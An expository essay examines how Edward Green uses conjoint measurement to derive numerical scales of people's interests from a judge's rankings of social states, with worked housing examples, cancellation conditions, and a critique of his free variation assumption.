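# Conjoint measurement of interests and the assumption that each person's interest can vary freely

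## What a ranking of states says about interests, and what it leaves open

Conjoint measurement is a method that derives numerical scales from a ranking of combinations. Suppose someone ranks flats that differ in rent and in distance from work, without assigning numbers to anything. If the ranking obeys certain rules, the method yields one scale for rent and another for distance, so that ordering the flats by the sum of their two numbers reproduces the ranking.

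The economist Edward Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, uses conjoint measurement to measure how well people's interests fare. The combinations being ranked are whole situations of a community, and the person ranking them is a member of that community who may care about the others. Green derives numbers for each person's interest from this ranking. The derivation assumes that for any mix of good and bad fortune across people, some possible situation contains exactly that mix, an assumption Green himself calls "inordinately strong". It is not obvious how much of the result holds under a weaker assumption, or what the numbers compare.

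### Interests and preferences

A *social state* is a complete description of one possible situation of the whole community: who lives where, who owns what, who does what to whom. Welfare economists usually attach one ranking of social states to each person, but Green attaches two. A person's *preference relation* ranks states by which the person would rather have. The person's *interest relation* ranks them by how well they provide for the person's objective interest, whatever the person wants. Green uses "objective interest" to mean any notion of well-being that an index of facts about someone's situation could capture, such as access to basic necessities or something wider, like the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods". The theory works the same way for any such notion. An *interest level* for a person is the set of all states that serve that person's interest equally well.

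The reason for keeping two rankings comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society has jurisdiction over a person's conduct as soon as it harms the interests of others, and that otherwise the person should be free to act and take the consequences. This principle would permit almost nothing if every dislike counted as a harm, since somebody dislikes nearly everything. Mill knew that many people do count their distaste as an injury, and he gives the example of a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, replies that they disregard his by persisting in their worship. Mill answers that the two feelings are no more on a par than a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it. The comparison is imperfect, because the purse would serve the thief's interest, but the point about the bigot does not depend on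 it. The bigot's preference is real and may be strong, but on Mill's view it does not make his neighbour's worship harmful to his interest.

A story by the economist Amartya Sen, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, shows how much the two rankings can differ. Lewd and Prude must decide who, if anyone, reads *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, and would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Suppose nobody is reading the book and Lewd starts to. Prude opposes this change, so it is not a Pareto improvement, which is a change that at least one person prefers and nobody opposes. But Mill's principle permits it if it does not affect Prude's interest. Most of Green's paper is about the difference between these two tests,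 and its main theorem is that they agree under his assumptions.

For that to happen, preferences must be linked to interests. Green assumes that when two states serve everybody else's interest equally well, a person prefers whichever serves their own interest better. People may still care about each other, but only about how well each other's interests are served. This is a substantial restriction. If reading a novel changes nobody's interest, Sen's Prude violates it, because he has a strict preference between two states that are equally good for everyone's interest. Where the assumption holds, each of a person's preferences is a judgment about a trade-off between people's interests. We can call someone whose preferences are read this way a *judge*.

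### Order without distance

An interest relation is only a ranking. We can represent it by assigning higher numbers to states that serve the interest better, but many different sets of numbers represent it equally well.

The usual terms come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On an *ordinal scale* only the order of the numbers matters, so one can replace 1, 2, 3 with 1, 10, 11, or a scale *u* with any increasing function of *u*. On an *interval scale* one can change only the zero and the unit, which means replacing *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive. Ratios of differences are therefore meaningful on an interval scale, but ratios of the readings themselves are not. For example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is half as large as a rise from 20 to 40, and it is still half as large in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 36 degrees.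 But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Economists often say "cardinal" where Stevens says "interval".

Green has a small example that makes the difference concrete. A person's interest depends only on the kind of house they live in, and there are four kinds, from worst to best: hovel, cottage, mansion, palace. Would a move from a cottage to a palace do more for this person's interest than a move from a cottage to a mansion? Yes, and the ranking is enough to show it, because the second move covers only part of the ground that the first one covers. Would a move from a mansion to a palace do more than a move from a hovel to a cottage? Here the ranking is no help. Neither move contains the other, and one can fit numbers to the ranking that give either answer:

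| | Hovel | Cottage | Mansion | Palace | Gain, hovel to cottage | Gain, mansion to palace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Second set | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Both sets preserve the order of the houses, and in both, going from the cottage to the palace is a larger gain than going from the cottage to the mansion (3 against 1 in the first set, 2 against 1 in the second). They disagree on the question about the hovel and the palace, and changing the zero and unit cannot reconcile them. The hovel is at 0 in both sets, so moving the cottage from 1 to 3 means multiplying by 3, which would put the mansion at 6 instead of 4. The two sets therefore carry the same information as ordinal scales but are incompatible as interval scales.

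Four kinds of house allow six upward moves, which make fifteen pairs to compare. The ranking settles the nine pairs in which one move contains the other. The other six can go either way, because the ranking fixes only that each of the three steps (hovel to cottage, cottage to mansion, mansion to palace) is a gain. These six are not all independent. Hovel to mansion and cottage to palace share the middle step, so comparing them amounts to comparing hovel to cottage with mansion to palace. Raschka (2024), in *Essays in Welfare Economics*, makes the general point that someone's ranking of levels implies only comparisons between a whole gain and its parts. Adding more kinds of house, even a continuous range, would not change this, because one could still stretch the bottom of the scale and squeeze the top without altering the order.

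Green calls it uncontroversial that moving from a hovel to a decent house helps someone more than moving from there to a mansion, and he thinks people widely share intuitions of this sort. He is probably right. But the intuition draws on knowledge of what living in a hovel is like, which a ranking of the houses does not contain. A theory that starts from rankings alone therefore needs another source for that information.

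### Which comparisons a sum needs

With a second person in the picture, there are three kinds of comparison to keep apart. Let the two people be *i* and *j*.

- **Differences for one person.** Does *j* gain more by moving from a mansion to a palace than by moving from a hovel to a cottage?
- **Differences for two people.** Does *j* gain more by moving from a hovel to a cottage than *i* loses by moving from a mansion to a cottage?
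- **Levels of two people.** Is *j* in a cottage worse off than *i* in a mansion?

The last question is harder than the houses make it look. The same cottage may serve *j* much worse than *i* if *j* cannot climb the stairs.

Suppose we rank social states by the sum of people's interests. In one state *i* has a palace and *j* a hovel, and in another both have cottages. With the first set of numbers for both people, the unequal state wins, scoring 4 + 0 = 4 against 1 + 1 = 2. If we multiply all of *j*'s numbers by ten, every comparison among *j*'s own gains stays the same, so the new numbers are just as good an interval scale for *j*. But the unequal state still scores 4 and the equal state now scores 11, so the equal state wins. If we instead add 100 to each of *j*'s original numbers, the totals are 104 and 102. The unequal state wins by the same margin as at the start, even though *j* in a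 hovel now has a far higher number than *i* in a palace.

Ranking states by the sum of people's interests requires comparing differences in one person's interest with differences in another's. A separate interval scale for each person is not enough, because the ranking depends on how large *j*'s unit is relative to *i*'s. Levels need not be compared between people, because moving one person's zero adds the same amount to every state's total.

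According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when welfare is summed, each person's welfare function *W* may be replaced by *aW* + *b*, where *b* can differ from person to person but *a* must be the same for everyone. Sen proved that if *a* can differ too, so that each person has a separate interval scale, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds. With more than two states to rank, no rule for turning individual welfare into a social ranking satisfies Arrow's conditions, which include respect for unanimity and the absence of a dictator.

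Raschka reaches a similar conclusion without starting from numbers, by imposing two ethical conditions on a social ranking. The first is that making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement. The second is that when two people's interests conflict, one state can rank above another only if the person who gains from it gains more than the other loses, or starts from a lower level than the other ends up at. If one can compare gains across people but not levels, these conditions (with some technical ones) leave only the utilitarian sum. If one can compare levels but not gains, except where one gain contains another, they leave only leximin, the rule that puts the worst-off person first and uses the next-worst-off to break ties. On this account, a utilitarian and a defender of leximin could share all their ethical premises and differ only about which comparisons make sense.

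### Trade-offs as a source of distance

The missing comparisons could come from something outside both people that each can measure. Two people who disagree about lengths, for example, can hold the same stick against both objects. For utilities, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained in 1957, "we do not seem to have any 'outside thing'" that both persons could measure. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) takes that passage as its epigraph, but its simplest example does include such a thing. Each extra unit of a certain commodity adds one unit to everybody's utility, however much of it or of anything else they already have. Green's community has judges instead of a commodity of this kind.

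Let *i* be the judge, and consider four social states:

| State | *i* lives in a | *j* lives in a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mansion | mansion |
| 2 | cottage | palace |
| 3 | mansion | hovel |
| 4 | cottage | cottage |

Suppose that *i* prefers state 2 to state 1, and state 3 to state 4. Then *i* would give up a mansion for a cottage to move *j* from a mansion to a palace, but would not make the same sacrifice to move *j* from a hovel to a cottage. Green interprets this pair of preferences as a judgment that the move to the palace makes the larger difference to *j*'s interest, because that gain outweighs the sacrifice and the other does not. Only the first set of numbers above fits this judge. Most people would find these priorities odd, but the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for a judge with the opposite preferences.

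The resulting comparison is of the first kind, between two gains of one person, and it is *i*'s opinion, which *j* or anyone else may reject. It also assumes that the sacrifice matters equally to *i* whether *j* starts out in a mansion or a hovel. Still, we can use a ranking of combinations to answer a question that we couldn't answer with the ranking of houses. Conjoint measurement extends this method to a whole scale. It uses sacrifices that exactly balance gains to build a series of equal steps (a "standard sequence"), and relies on consistency rules called cancellation conditions to keep the answers from contradicting each other.

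This comparison requires certain social states to exist. If no state puts *j* in a palace while *i* has a cottage, there is no state 2 for *i* to weigh against state 1, and *j*'s two gains can't be compared in this way. Green's assumption requires every combination of people and houses to occur. With four kinds of house, there are sixteen combinations for two people and more than a million for ten. The comparison above used four. It remains open how many combinations, and which ones, are necessary for a judge's preferences to determine a whole scale.

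## How conjoint measurement turns trade-offs into a scale

The classical theory assumes that every combination of levels is available and specifies which rankings of those combinations determine a whole scale. Economists and psychologists arrived at it separately. The theorem that Green uses comes from economist Gerard Debreu's 1959 discussion paper *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, which appeared in a book a year later. R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published their own version for psychologists in 1964. The standard treatment of the theory is in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by Luce, David Krantz, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky.

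Psychologists had a particular reason to want such a theory. According to Luce and Suppes in *Representational Measurement Theory*, a number of physicists and philosophers of physics had concluded by the 1940s that psychology could not measure anything. Luce and Suppes agree that the classical methods for measuring length and mass mostly do not suit psychology, but they think the critics were wrong to infer that no other method would.

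Welfare economics has an earlier forerunner in Fleming's *A Cardinal Concept of Welfare* (1952), which starts from ethical postulates and goes on to what he calls the "mutual measurement of welfare and well-beings". Economists remember the paper for a result close to Debreu's: if the right way to settle a conflict between some people never depends on how well off everyone else is, then social welfare is a sum with one term per person. But Fleming ranks states ethically for society as a whole, while Green's rankings belong to individual members. Debreu later proved the general theorem, which applies to components of any kind.

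### From rods to sacrifices

*Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot's introduction for people who analyse decisions with several criteria, begins with someone on a desert island who wants to measure some rods. Laying rods side by side shows which are longer, so the islander can put them in order. To measure length in units, the islander makes copies of a standard rod and lays them end to end. A rod longer than seven copies and shorter than eight is between 7 and 8 units long, and using a shorter standard rod narrows that range.

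We can't lay two improvements in someone's life end to end, but we can fix a change in one component and find which changes in another balance it. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a consultant choosing an office. The consultant would accept five more minutes of commuting if the share of clients living nearby rose from 70% to 78%. Starting from 78%, the share would have to rise to 88% to balance the same five minutes. The rises of eight and ten percentage points are therefore equal steps for this consultant, because each balances the same loss. Levels found this way form a standard sequence.

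### A standard sequence for housing

As before, *i* is the judge and *j* is the other person, but this judge has different priorities from the one in the earlier example. We write *(mansion, hovel)* for the state in which *i* has a mansion and *j* has a hovel. We also add two kinds of home between the hovel and the cottage, a shack and a cabin, with the cabin slightly better than the shack.

The fixed sacrifice is *i*'s move from a mansion to a cottage. Starting from (mansion, hovel), we ask how good a home *j* would have to get for *i* to be exactly indifferent about making this sacrifice. Suppose the answer is a shack. We then put *i* back in the mansion, start *j* in the shack, and ask again. Continuing in this way, suppose we get five pairs of states between which *i* is indifferent:

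| Step | *i* has a mansion and *j* has a | *i* has a cottage and *j* has a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hovel | shack |
| 2 | shack | cabin |
| 3 | cabin | cottage |
| 4 | cottage | mansion |
| 5 | mansion | palace |

Now suppose that *i*'s ranking comes from a sum *f* + *g*, where *f* depends only on *i*'s home and *g* only on *j*'s. The first row then means that

*f*(mansion) + *g*(hovel) = *f*(cottage) + *g*(shack),

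and therefore

*g*(shack) − *g*(hovel) = *f*(mansion) − *f*(cottage).

The right-hand side is the size of the sacrifice. It is the same in every row, so all five steps are equal, and we can take their size as the unit. Three steps lead from the hovel to the cottage, so *g*(cottage) − *g*(hovel) = 3. One step leads from the mansion to the palace, so *g*(palace) − *g*(mansion) = 1, and the first gain is three times the second.

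If we put the hovel at 0, the cottage is at 3, the mansion at 4 and the palace at 5. This is the second of the two sets of numbers that we could not choose between using only the ranking of houses.

The steps usually won't end exactly at the home we want to measure. If the fourth step ended at a home somewhat better than the mansion, we would know only that the mansion lies between 3 and 4. A smaller sacrifice, such as *i* giving up a garden, would give shorter steps and a closer estimate, just as a shorter rod gives a closer estimate of length.

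According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, decision analysts seldom use the method. People have to state exact indifferences, often between situations that don't exist, and an error in one step carries over to the later ones, so if *i* misjudges the shack, every later mark is off. This is a minor problem for Green, who takes preferences as given without interviewing anybody, but it would be a serious one for anyone who wanted numbers for actual people.

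The arithmetic above is trivial once *f* and *g* exist. Most of the theory is about which rankings can be represented by a sum.

### A judge whose trade-offs conflict

Green describes a judge for whom no such sum exists. It is the judge from the earlier example, who would give up a mansion for a cottage to get *j* from a mansion to a palace but not from a hovel to a cottage. Green now adds that this judge would move from a cottage to a hovel to get *j* from a hovel to a cottage, but not to get *j* from a mansion to a palace. Going by the sacrifice of the mansion, *j*'s move to the palace matters more than the move to the cottage. Going by the sacrifice of the cottage, it matters less. (Green describes the sacrifice of the mansion once as a move to a cottage and once as a move from a palace to a mansion. The conflict arises either way.)

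If the judge's ranking came from a sum, the sacrifice of the mansion would give

*g*(palace) − *g*(mansion) > *f*(mansion) − *f*(cottage) > *g*(cottage) − *g*(hovel),

and the sacrifice of the cottage would give

*g*(cottage) − *g*(hovel) > *f*(cottage) − *f*(hovel) > *g*(palace) − *g*(mansion).

No numbers satisfy both lines.

It is easy to miss the conflict when looking at the judge's preferences as a whole. Here is a complete ranking of twelve states that includes all four of them, with 12 for the best state and 1 for the worst:

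| | *j*: hovel | *j*: cottage | *j*: mansion | *j*: palace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *i*: mansion | 6 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| *i*: cottage | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| *i*: hovel | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The numbers rise from left to right in every row and from bottom to top in every column, so a better home for either person is always an improvement, whatever home the other has. This judge therefore satisfies *separability*, which requires that trade-offs among some people's interests not depend on the interest levels of the rest. With only two people, separability requires only that the judge rank each person's levels in the same order whatever the other's level.

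The rule that this judge breaks is *triple cancellation*, which Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, uses as one of two ways to characterise sums of two terms. Let ≥ mean "at least as good as, for the judge", and write *i*'s level first. For any levels *s*, *t*, *v*, *w* of *i* and *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* of *j*, the rule is:

if (*t*, *b*) ≥ (*s*, *a*), and (*s*, *c*) ≥ (*t*, *d*), and (*v*, *a*) ≥ (*w*, *b*), then (*v*, *c*) ≥ (*w*, *d*).

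We can treat the moves from *t* to *s* and from *w* to *v* as sacrifices by *i*, and the moves from *b* to *a* and from *d* to *c* as gains for *j*. The first two comparisons, which both involve the sacrifice from *t* to *s*, imply that the gain from *d* to *c* is at least as large as the gain from *b* to *a*. If the smaller gain justifies the sacrifice from *w* to *v*, the larger one must justify it too. For Green's judge, the smaller gain is *j*'s move from hovel to cottage, and the larger is *j*'s move from mansion to palace. The judge would accept *i*'s move from cottage to hovel to bring about the smaller gain, so (hovel, palace) should be at least as good as (cottage, mansion), but these two states have ranks 7 and 8.

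### Double cancellation

Green does not assume triple cancellation. He assumes a simpler rule, *double cancellation*, which involves only three levels of each person's interest. Let *a*, *b*, *c* now be levels of *i* and *x*, *y*, *z* levels of *j*:

if (*a*, *y*) ≥ (*b*, *x*) and (*b*, *z*) ≥ (*c*, *y*), then (*a*, *z*) ≥ (*c*, *x*).

Any ranking that comes from a sum satisfies this rule. The two premises become

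*f*(*a*) + *g*(*y*) ≥ *f*(*b*) + *g*(*x*),
*f*(*b*) + *g*(*z*) ≥ *f*(*c*) + *g*(*y*).

When we add these, *f*(*b*) and *g*(*y*) appear on both sides. Cancelling them leaves *f*(*a*) + *g*(*z*) ≥ *f*(*c*) + *g*(*x*), which is the conclusion. (In Green's own formula, one has to read the interest levels that should cancel as equal. The formula as printed requires only that one be at least as good as the other, and then the terms don't cancel.)

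Bouyssou and Pirlot have an example of a separable ranking that breaks the rule. With houses in place of their letters, and 9 for the best state, it looks like this:

| | *j*: hovel | *j*: cottage | *j*: mansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i*: mansion | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| *i*: cottage | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| *i*: hovel | 1 | 3 | 4 |

This judge would move *i* from a cottage to a hovel in order to move *j* from a hovel to a cottage (rank 3 against rank 2, counting from the bottom). The judge would also move *i* from a mansion to a cottage in order to move *j* from a cottage to a mansion (8 against 7). Together, these exchanges move *i* from a mansion to a hovel and *j* from a hovel to a mansion. Since the judge considers each exchange an improvement, the combination should be one too. But the judge ranks (hovel, mansion) fourth and (mansion, hovel) sixth, and so would refuse it.

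Double cancellation does not rule out Green's inconsistent judge within the twelve states above. There are four ways to choose three of *j*'s four homes, and the condition holds in each of the four resulting tables. The judge's ranking satisfies both separability and double cancellation, but no sum reproduces it.

Green can exclude this judge only because he also assumes that states form a *connected set*, one that does not fall into separate pieces. This means there are many more levels between a hovel and a palace. Wakker proves that on a connected product set, for a continuous ranking in which both people's interests matter, separability and double cancellation together are equivalent to triple cancellation. (His proof uses the Thomsen condition, which is double cancellation with "exactly as good as" in place of "at least as good as".) No matter how we fill in the missing levels of the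 twelve-state ranking, one of the assumptions must fail somewhere.

Connectedness and continuity can therefore have empirical consequences when combined with the other conditions. Green says that his technical assumptions about the set of states do not seem to raise significant issues of interpretation. Taken alone, they don't, since no finite set of observed preferences could refute them. But Wakker warns that such conditions should be judged together with the others, because the combination can conflict with observations that are compatible with each condition separately, as in the case of the twelve-state judge.

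### Why a third person helps

If at least three people's interests matter to the judge, separability is enough and we no longer need to assume double cancellation. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain that separability is a much stronger assumption in this case. With two people, it requires only that the ranking of each person's levels not depend on how the other fares. With three, it also requires that trade-offs between any two people not depend on how the third fares.

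A short derivation shows how this works. Add a third person *k*, whose level is *p* in both premises of double cancellation:

(*a*, *y*, *p*) ≥ (*b*, *x*, *p*) and (*b*, *z*, *p*) ≥ (*c*, *y*, *p*).

We choose a level *q* for *k* such that moving *k* from *p* to *q* makes the same difference to the judge as moving *i* from *a* to *b*. By separability, this holds whatever *j*'s level is. So (*b*, *x*, *p*) and (*a*, *x*, *q*) are equally good, and so are (*b*, *z*, *p*) and (*a*, *z*, *q*).

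1. Replacing (*b*, *x*, *p*) in the first premise gives (*a*, *y*, *p*) ≥ (*a*, *x*, *q*). Since *i* has level *a* on both sides, separability allows us to change it to *c* on both sides, which gives (*c*, *y*, *p*) ≥ (*c*, *x*, *q*).
2. Replacing (*b*, *z*, *p*) in the second premise gives (*a*, *z*, *q*) ≥ (*c*, *y*, *p*). Together with step 1, this gives (*a*, *z*, *q*) ≥ (*c*, *x*, *q*).
3. Now *k* has level *q* on both sides. Changing it back to *p* gives (*a*, *z*, *p*) ≥ (*c*, *x*, *p*), the conclusion of double cancellation.

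Changes in *k*'s interest give us a common measure for changes in *i*'s and *j*'s. With only two people, there is no such measure. The derivation assumes that a suitable level *q* exists. If *k*'s interest can't vary enough to match the difference between *a* and *b*, we have to work with smaller differences and combine the results.

Whether double cancellation is needed depends on how many people the judge cares about, not on the size of the community. If a judge cares only about themselves and one other person, their preferences must satisfy double cancellation even in a community of ten. A judge who cares only about themselves makes no trade-offs between people, so their preferences match their own interest relation. Green can still represent these preferences by numbers, but the numbers form only an ordinal scale.

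Separability is a strong assumption, which makes it easier to doubt. Whether people's concern for others is separable is a question about their preferences that no theorem can settle.

### Existence and uniqueness

Luce and Suppes distinguish two basic problems for any theory of measurement. The first is to show that suitable numbers exist, and the second is to find out how far the ranking determines them. Conjoint measurement needs two more conditions to solve both problems.

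The first condition is *solvability*, which guarantees that exact balances exist. It concerns two states in which every level is fixed except *j*'s level in the second. If one level for *j* would make the second state at least as good as the first, and another would make it at most as good, then restricted solvability requires that some level make the two states equally good. Unrestricted solvability requires a balancing level in every case. Bouyssou and Pirlot show how demanding that is with the example of a firm that could invest in software or in the cocaine market. Some level of profit would have to make cocaine exactly as attractive as software, however much the investment hurt the firm's image. Restricted solvability doesn't imply this, and it is enough for the theorem.

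The *Archimedean condition* requires that a standard sequence have only finitely many steps between any two levels. Without it, there could be an endless series of improvements to *j*'s cottage, each balancing the same small sacrifice by *i*, that never made *j* as well off as in a palace. No number could then represent the palace, because equal positive steps eventually exceed any number.

We can now state the theorem. Suppose that a judge ranks all states in a product set, that restricted solvability holds for each person, and that at least two people's interests matter to the judge. Then the ranking has an *additive representation*, one term per person, if and only if it

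- is complete and transitive,
- satisfies separability,
- satisfies the Archimedean condition, and
- satisfies double cancellation, in case exactly two people's interests matter.

The ranking determines the numbers up to a common unit and a separate zero for each person. If the sum of *f* and *g* represents the ranking, the only other pairs of functions whose sum does so are α*f* + β and α*g* + γ, where α is positive and the same for both. In the housing example, we could double both people's numbers, or add 100 to *j*'s alone, and still represent the same ranking. If we doubled only *j*'s numbers, the shack would be worth 2 units more than the hovel while *i*'s sacrifice was still worth 1, so the numbers would no longer match the judge's indifference at the first step.

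Ranking states by a sum of interests required this kind of common unit. But the unit here comes from how much *i* would give up for *j*, which doesn't settle whether it compares their interests or only expresses how much *i* cares about *j*.

The uniqueness result applies only to sums. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that we could replace each term by its exponential and multiply instead of adding, without changing the ranking. The hovel, cottage, mansion and palace would then have the numbers 1, 20.1, 54.6 and 148.4 instead of 0, 3, 4 and 5. The gain from hovel to cottage would change from 3 to 19.1 and the gain from mansion to palace from 1 to 93.8, so the second gain would become the larger one.

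In both forms, it takes three balancing steps to get from the hovel to the cottage and one to get from the mansion to the palace. Calling the first gain three times as large as the second therefore relies on Green's interpretation that gains balancing the same sacrifice are equal differences in interest. This is a natural way to read the judge's preferences, but the ranking doesn't require it.

### Two forms of the theorem

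The algebraic version, which assumes solvability and the Archimedean condition, goes back to Luce and Tukey. Debreu's topological version assumes that each person's levels form a connected set and that the judge's ranking is continuous, so if every state in a converging sequence is at least as good as a given state, the limit is too.

Krantz and colleagues showed that Debreu's assumptions imply both solvability and the Archimedean condition. The converse is false, because levels that come in equal steps, like the whole numbers, can satisfy the algebraic conditions even though they form a set of separate points.

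For a time the topological version still had one advantage, because Debreu also proved that the numerical functions are continuous. Green needs this for his later arguments. He says in a footnote that he doesn't know whether the functions in the algebraic proof are continuous, so he keeps Debreu's additional assumption that some countable set of states comes arbitrarily close to every state. Wakker had answered this question in 1988, six years before Green's first draft. He showed that every additive representation is continuous if the ranking is continuous, the levels form connected sets, and at least two people's interests matter. Green therefore didn't need the additional assumption at this point in the argument.

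### The proof, and the states it uses

The proof for two people builds a standard sequence for each of them and then checks that the two fit together. Write (*m*, *n*) for the state in which *i* is at mark *m* and *j* at mark *n*. These are the states that each step needs:

| Step | States that must exist |
|---|---|
| Choose a starting state and a better level for *i*, which sets the unit | (0, 0) and (1, 0) |
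| Mark equal steps for *j*, choosing mark *n* + 1 so that (0, *n* + 1) is as good as (1, *n*) | (0, *n*) and (1, *n*) for every *n* |
| Mark equal steps for *i*, choosing mark *m* + 1 so that (*m* + 1, 0) is as good as (*m*, 1) | (*m*, 0) and (*m*, 1) for every *m* |
| Show that states with equal totals are equally good | Every point (*m*, *n*) of the grid |
| Show that a higher total is better | Every point of the grid |
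| Repeat with smaller and smaller units | The points of ever finer grids |

Solvability guarantees that there is a level for *j* that gives an exact balance. Free variation guarantees that there is a state in which *j* is at that level and *i* is at whatever level the argument requires.

The step about equal totals relies on double cancellation. For a total of 2, the construction makes (0, 2) and (2, 0) both as good as (1, 1). For a total of 3, it makes (0, 3) as good as (1, 2), and (3, 0) as good as (2, 1), but it doesn't connect (1, 2) with (2, 1). Double cancellation connects them, because we already know that (2, 0) is as good as (0, 2) and that (0, 1) is as good as (1, 0). If we add the corresponding equations, the terms for zero cancel, leaving (2, 1) as good as (1, 2). The same reasoning extends to larger totals.

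Debreu's proof treats this as a problem in geometry. According to the summary in the 1983 reprint of his paper, the main idea comes from the mathematicians Gerhard Thomsen and Wilhelm Blaschke. We draw three families of curves on a plane: one on which *i*'s level is constant, one on which *j*'s level is constant, and one that connects states the judge finds equally good. The problem is to determine whether we can stretch the plane, without tearing it, so that each family becomes a set of parallel straight lines. If we can, the stretched coordinates are the scales we want, because equally good states then lie on straight lines along which the total is constant.

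This requires certain hexagons in the grid to close. One such hexagon surrounds (1, 1) and has corners at (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 0). Five of its sides lie on curves of the three families by construction. The sixth, from (1, 2) to (2, 1), lies on such a curve only if the judge finds those two states equally good.

Separability is enough to show that a higher total is better. Since (1, 0) is better than (0, 0), (1, *n*) is better than (0, *n*) for every *n*, so a total of *n* + 1 is better than a total of *n*. The last step uses smaller units to locate the levels between the marks. The Archimedean condition ensures that each sequence passes any given level after finitely many steps.

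Debreu's version of the theorem treats a state as a list with a separate entry for each person, such as the house each one lives in. This leaves no room for public goods such as a park, which is one fact about the community but may affect everyone's interest. To apply the theorem to interests, Green therefore replaces each state with the list of interest levels it gives people. This loses nothing relevant, because a judge who cares only about interests is indifferent between states with the same list. Free variation guarantees that every list belongs to at least one state. Green also makes a technical assumption, roughly that a small change in one state can always be matched for *j* by a small change in any state that serves *j*'s interest equally well. This allows Green to carry Debreu's continuity conditions over to the lists.

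If we already know that a judge's ranking comes from a sum, we need only a little free variation to find *j*'s scale. The table of balancing steps for housing involved only ten states, and *i* had either a mansion or a cottage in each. The proof needs the whole grid because it has to establish that there is such a sum, and therefore that every other sacrifice would lead to the same scale. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that their theorems for this setting hold only when every combination is present, and that results for incomplete sets are "not easy to obtain".

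## The view that free variation is a harmless idealization

Free variation is the assumption that for any states *x*₁, ..., *x*ₙ, one for each of the *n* people in the community, some state *y* gives every person *i* the same interest level as *x*ᵢ does. Green would have preferred a weaker assumption, but he doesn't think this one limits his results.

In the housing example with three people, *x*₁ might be a state in which the first person has a palace, *x*₂ one in which the second has a hovel, and *x*₃ one in which the third has a cottage. There must then be a single state in which all three people have these houses. The same goes for every other way of assigning four kinds of house to three people, so all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations must exist.

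This is less demanding than it sounds, because *y* only has to match interest levels, not the facts behind them. Suppose that *i* owns the only bakery in the village in *x*₁, and *j* owns it in *x*₂. They can't both be its sole owner, but in *y*, *i* could own the bakery and *j* could own an inn that serves *j*'s interest just as well.

### From states to interest levels

Debreu's theorem requires the states themselves to form a product set, in which each person's interest depends only on their own entry. Free variation follows, since we can build *y* by taking the first person's entry from *x*₁, the second person's from *x*₂, and so on.

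The converse is false, because every combination of interest levels can occur even when we can't split a state into entries that vary independently. Suppose that a person's interest is their income plus the size of the village park, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The park belongs in everyone's entry, so the entries can't vary independently. If incomes have no upper limit, we can still produce every combination of interest levels by setting the park's size to 0 and giving each person an income equal to the level we want.

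If nobody's income can exceed 10, free variation fails. A person's interest level then ranges from 0, with no income and no park, to 11, which requires an income of 10 and a full-sized park. Each person can be at either level, but no state puts *i* at 11 and *j* at 0, because it would have to both contain the park and lack it. Free variation therefore allows public goods only if private goods can make up for their effects.

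Free variation makes the lists of interest levels a product set, but Green also has to show that the judge's ranking of these lists is continuous. He knows only that the ranking of states is continuous. If lists with nearly the same levels came only from states that were far apart, the ranking of lists might not be continuous.

This is why he needs the technical assumption about matching small changes. Suppose two states *y* and *z* serve *j*'s interest equally well. He assumes that for any neighbourhood of *z*, however small, *y* has a neighbourhood in which every state serves *j* exactly as well as some state in that neighbourhood of *z*.

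That can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose *j*'s interest is having enough food, and food beyond a certain amount makes no difference to it. A state in which *j* has just enough and a state in which *j* has twice as much then serve *j*'s interest equally well. Taking away a little food harms *j* in the first state, but no small change harms *j* in the second, so no small change there can match the first harm. Interest in the sense of adequate access to necessities, one of Green's own examples, could easily work like this.

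The problem arises only if there are public goods. For communities without them, Green's main theorem can be stated with a product set of states instead of the technical assumption. If a community has both public goods and levels of sufficiency, the conclusion may still be true, but his proof doesn't establish it.

### Where else the proof uses free variation

Green does not assume from the start that a person's interest relation can compare any two states. Life as a monk and life as a surgeon might serve someone's interest in such different ways that neither serves it better and they don't serve it equally well. His Lemma 6 uses free variation to rule this out.

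Let *j* be a monk in *x* and a surgeon in *y*. Free variation implies that there is a state *z* in which *j*'s interest level is the same as in *x* and everyone else's is the same as in *y*. So *y* and *z* can differ only in how well they serve *j*. *j*'s preferences compare all states, including these two, and must agree with *j*'s interest where only that interest is at stake. So *y* and *z* are comparable in terms of *j*'s interest. Since *x* and *z* serve *j* equally well, *x* and *y* are comparable too.

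Someone who believes in incomparable lives should therefore doubt the assumptions behind the lemma. They could reject free variation, but they could also deny that *j* has a preference between every two states.

The lemma also removes an ambiguity in Mill's principle. A change that doesn't harm *j*'s interest could be one where the new state serves it at least as well as the old one, or one where the new state just doesn't serve it worse. These tests agree if all states are comparable, but if the lives of the monk and the surgeon are incomparable, moving *j* from one to the other passes only the second test.

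Incomparability comes up again in Mongin and Pivato's *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects* (2015), which covers sets that lack some combinations. They consider deriving a ranking of each component from a ranking of whole alternatives. This works on a product set, but on a smaller set the derived ranking can fail to compare some levels of a component, because no two alternatives differ only in those levels. Mongin and Pivato therefore assume a complete ranking of each component separately. Green could do the same for interests, though this would add an assumption.

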